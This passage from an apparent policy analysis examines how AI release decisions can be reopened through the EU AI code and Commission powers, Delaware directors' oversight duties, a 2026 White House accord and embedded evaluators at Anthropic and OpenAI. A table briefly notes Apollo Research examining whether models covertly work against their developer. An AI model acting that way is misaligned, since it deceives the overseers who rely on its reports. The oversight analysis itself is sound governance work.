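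Of these texts, the safety and security chapter comes closest to requiring reconsideration. A company that signs must set criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead with a model only if the model meets them. The condition still applies after release, so if the risks are no longer acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, the company must bring them back within its criteria. The chapter's list of measures includes restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary". The company writes the criteria and judges whether the model meets them, so it largely decides when it has to act.

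The company must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the model's risks. OpenAI (2026) designed its Frontier Governance Framework to fit the code, so the rules on updating this report are similar: the company lists in advance what could undermine its justification, and must assess the risks again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially done so. The chapter gives examples:

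- The model's capabilities have changed materially, for instance because it has new tools.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different products.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the earlier tests were materially inaccurate.

xAI's list of triggers is close to this one. The failed nerve-agent safeguard would very probably qualify, because the case for release rested on it. Since the new assessment has to end in a fresh judgement on whether the risk is acceptable, this amounts to a duty to reconsider.

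The timing is loose, however, because the company has a "reasonable" time after discovering a problem to finish the update, and then five business days to send it to the AI Office. If the company changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. Incident reports are due sooner. The company has two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

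The chapter also assigns responsibility for risk much as the three lines of defence do. Executives such as the head of research are the first line, and a chief risk officer or similar executive, who must not also run research or products, is the second. Internal auditors or outside assessors are the third, and a board committee or another independent body oversees all three. The company must give each of them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The chapter doesn't specify which of them can insist on a new assessment when the others see no need. The risk officer seems the natural choice, because that person would know the evidence without depending on the product's success.

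### The Commission's power to restrict a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, has been able to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $60 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.8 billion.

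The Commission would normally start by demanding documents. If they don't settle the matter, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The developer must give access to the model, including its source code if the Commission asks for it. The Commission may then open a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers good enough safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case without restricting the model.

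Outsiders can prompt this process. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint about its developer, and a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. Of all the provisions in these laws, the alert comes closest to giving people outside the company the power to call for a release decision to be reopened. But the Commission decides whether to take action, and the act sets no deadline for it.

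The power also applies only within the EU, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep it available elsewhere, or let its staff in California go on using it. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties. By late November 2026 the Commission had apparently not restricted any model, so nobody knows how quickly it would act.

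### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

Under Delaware law, directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about the company's most serious risks and to respond to warnings. The Court of Chancery described this duty of oversight in *In re Caremark* (1996). The Delaware Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach it if they fail to set up any system for reporting such risks to them, or if they have a system and consciously ignore the reports.

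*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people in 2015. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no requirement that managers report on it. Managers had received repeated alarming test results, but nothing in the minutes suggested that they had told the directors. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead anyway, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and the board needed its own way of hearing about it.

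The Boeing case is closer to a release decision. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and a second crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that employees' safety complaints had no way to reach the directors. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash as a public relations problem and did not consider grounding the 737 MAX. It kept flying for more than four months, until regulators around the world grounded it after the second crash. In 2021 the Court of Chancery ruled that these allegations, if true, amounted to both kinds of breach.

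At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether they were. The case then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience.

Few shareholders get far with a *Caremark* claim, which accuses directors of failing to oversee the company. The *Caremark* court called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, but the board normally decides whether the company sues. The shareholder must therefore first show that at least half the directors could not judge the claim fairly, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Showing this takes specific facts, which the shareholder must gather before the lawsuit gives any right to question witnesses. Shareholders usually get these facts by requesting board minutes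 and papers, a right that Delaware narrowed in 2025. The shareholder must then prove that the failure harmed the company and that the directors knew they were failing in their duty, since even gross carelessness isn't enough. Any damages go to the company rather than to people hurt by its product.

Model safety is probably as central to Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell, though the comparison is weaker for Amazon. But Anthropic and OpenAI both have board committees on safety, and a board that receives regular reports, even poor ones, has a good defence against the charge that it had no system. Courts are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk when the company broke no law. The state acts may change this. Once the law requires a company to follow its framework, directors who knowingly let it ignore the framework are tolerating illegal conduct, which is much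 easier to challenge in court.

Directors can meet this duty and still make the wrong decision. If Boeing's directors had studied the first crash and honestly concluded that the aircraft was safe, they would probably have escaped liability. A head of testing who wants a reluctant board to meet could point out that the directors' best protection is a record showing that they really reconsidered the decision. Officers also have reason to pass warnings on, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that they owe a duty of oversight within their own areas.

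### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and name an independent board committee to receive their reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*.

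The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a promise that the board committee will "ensure any issues identified are remediated". This is the most useful promise for someone who wants to reopen a release. If an auditor reported that a released model's safeguard didn't work, the committee would have to make sure someone fixed it, but the company could keep the model in use during the repair. The quoted terms don't let the auditor summon the committee, and they set no deadline for it to act.

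Anthropic and OpenAI already had board committees on safety, so that promise may have changed little at either company. Next, a new federal task force will report to the government on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due at the beginning of February 2027, 120 days after the task force was announced on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The most visible result so far concerns the outside evaluators.

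### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September 2026 to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement and named SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, adds that the METR researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up the right to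 block these assessments, but it can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the reason.

Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to have independent evaluators while controlling what most of them publish, so an outsider should check the terms of each agreement.

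OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers one run |
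| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the access falls well short of Altman's pledge, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, which are less demanding.

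The limits on conversation matter most to an employee with a concern. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A tester whose manager had dismissed her finding could not discuss it with these evaluators without OpenAI's involvement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

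Short visits also limit what evaluators can find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

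Apparently, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given an embedded evaluator the power to call for reconsideration. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank regulator can order a bank to stop a practice based on what its inspectors find. If METR concluded that a released Claude model was too dangerous, it could publish that view, as the reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports can, but the company could leave the model in use. Publication might still lead the company to act, because directors who ignored a public warning from an embedded evaluator would be easier to sue and would have more trouble justifying themselves to their own staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies'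 decisions.

A developer could give the findings that weight and still make every decision itself. Its release rules could require the board's safety committee to meet within five days if an embedded evaluator reports in writing that an assumption in the decision record is false, and to send the evaluator its reasons. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would learn how test results inform decisions to release a model, so it may be well placed to use such a rule.
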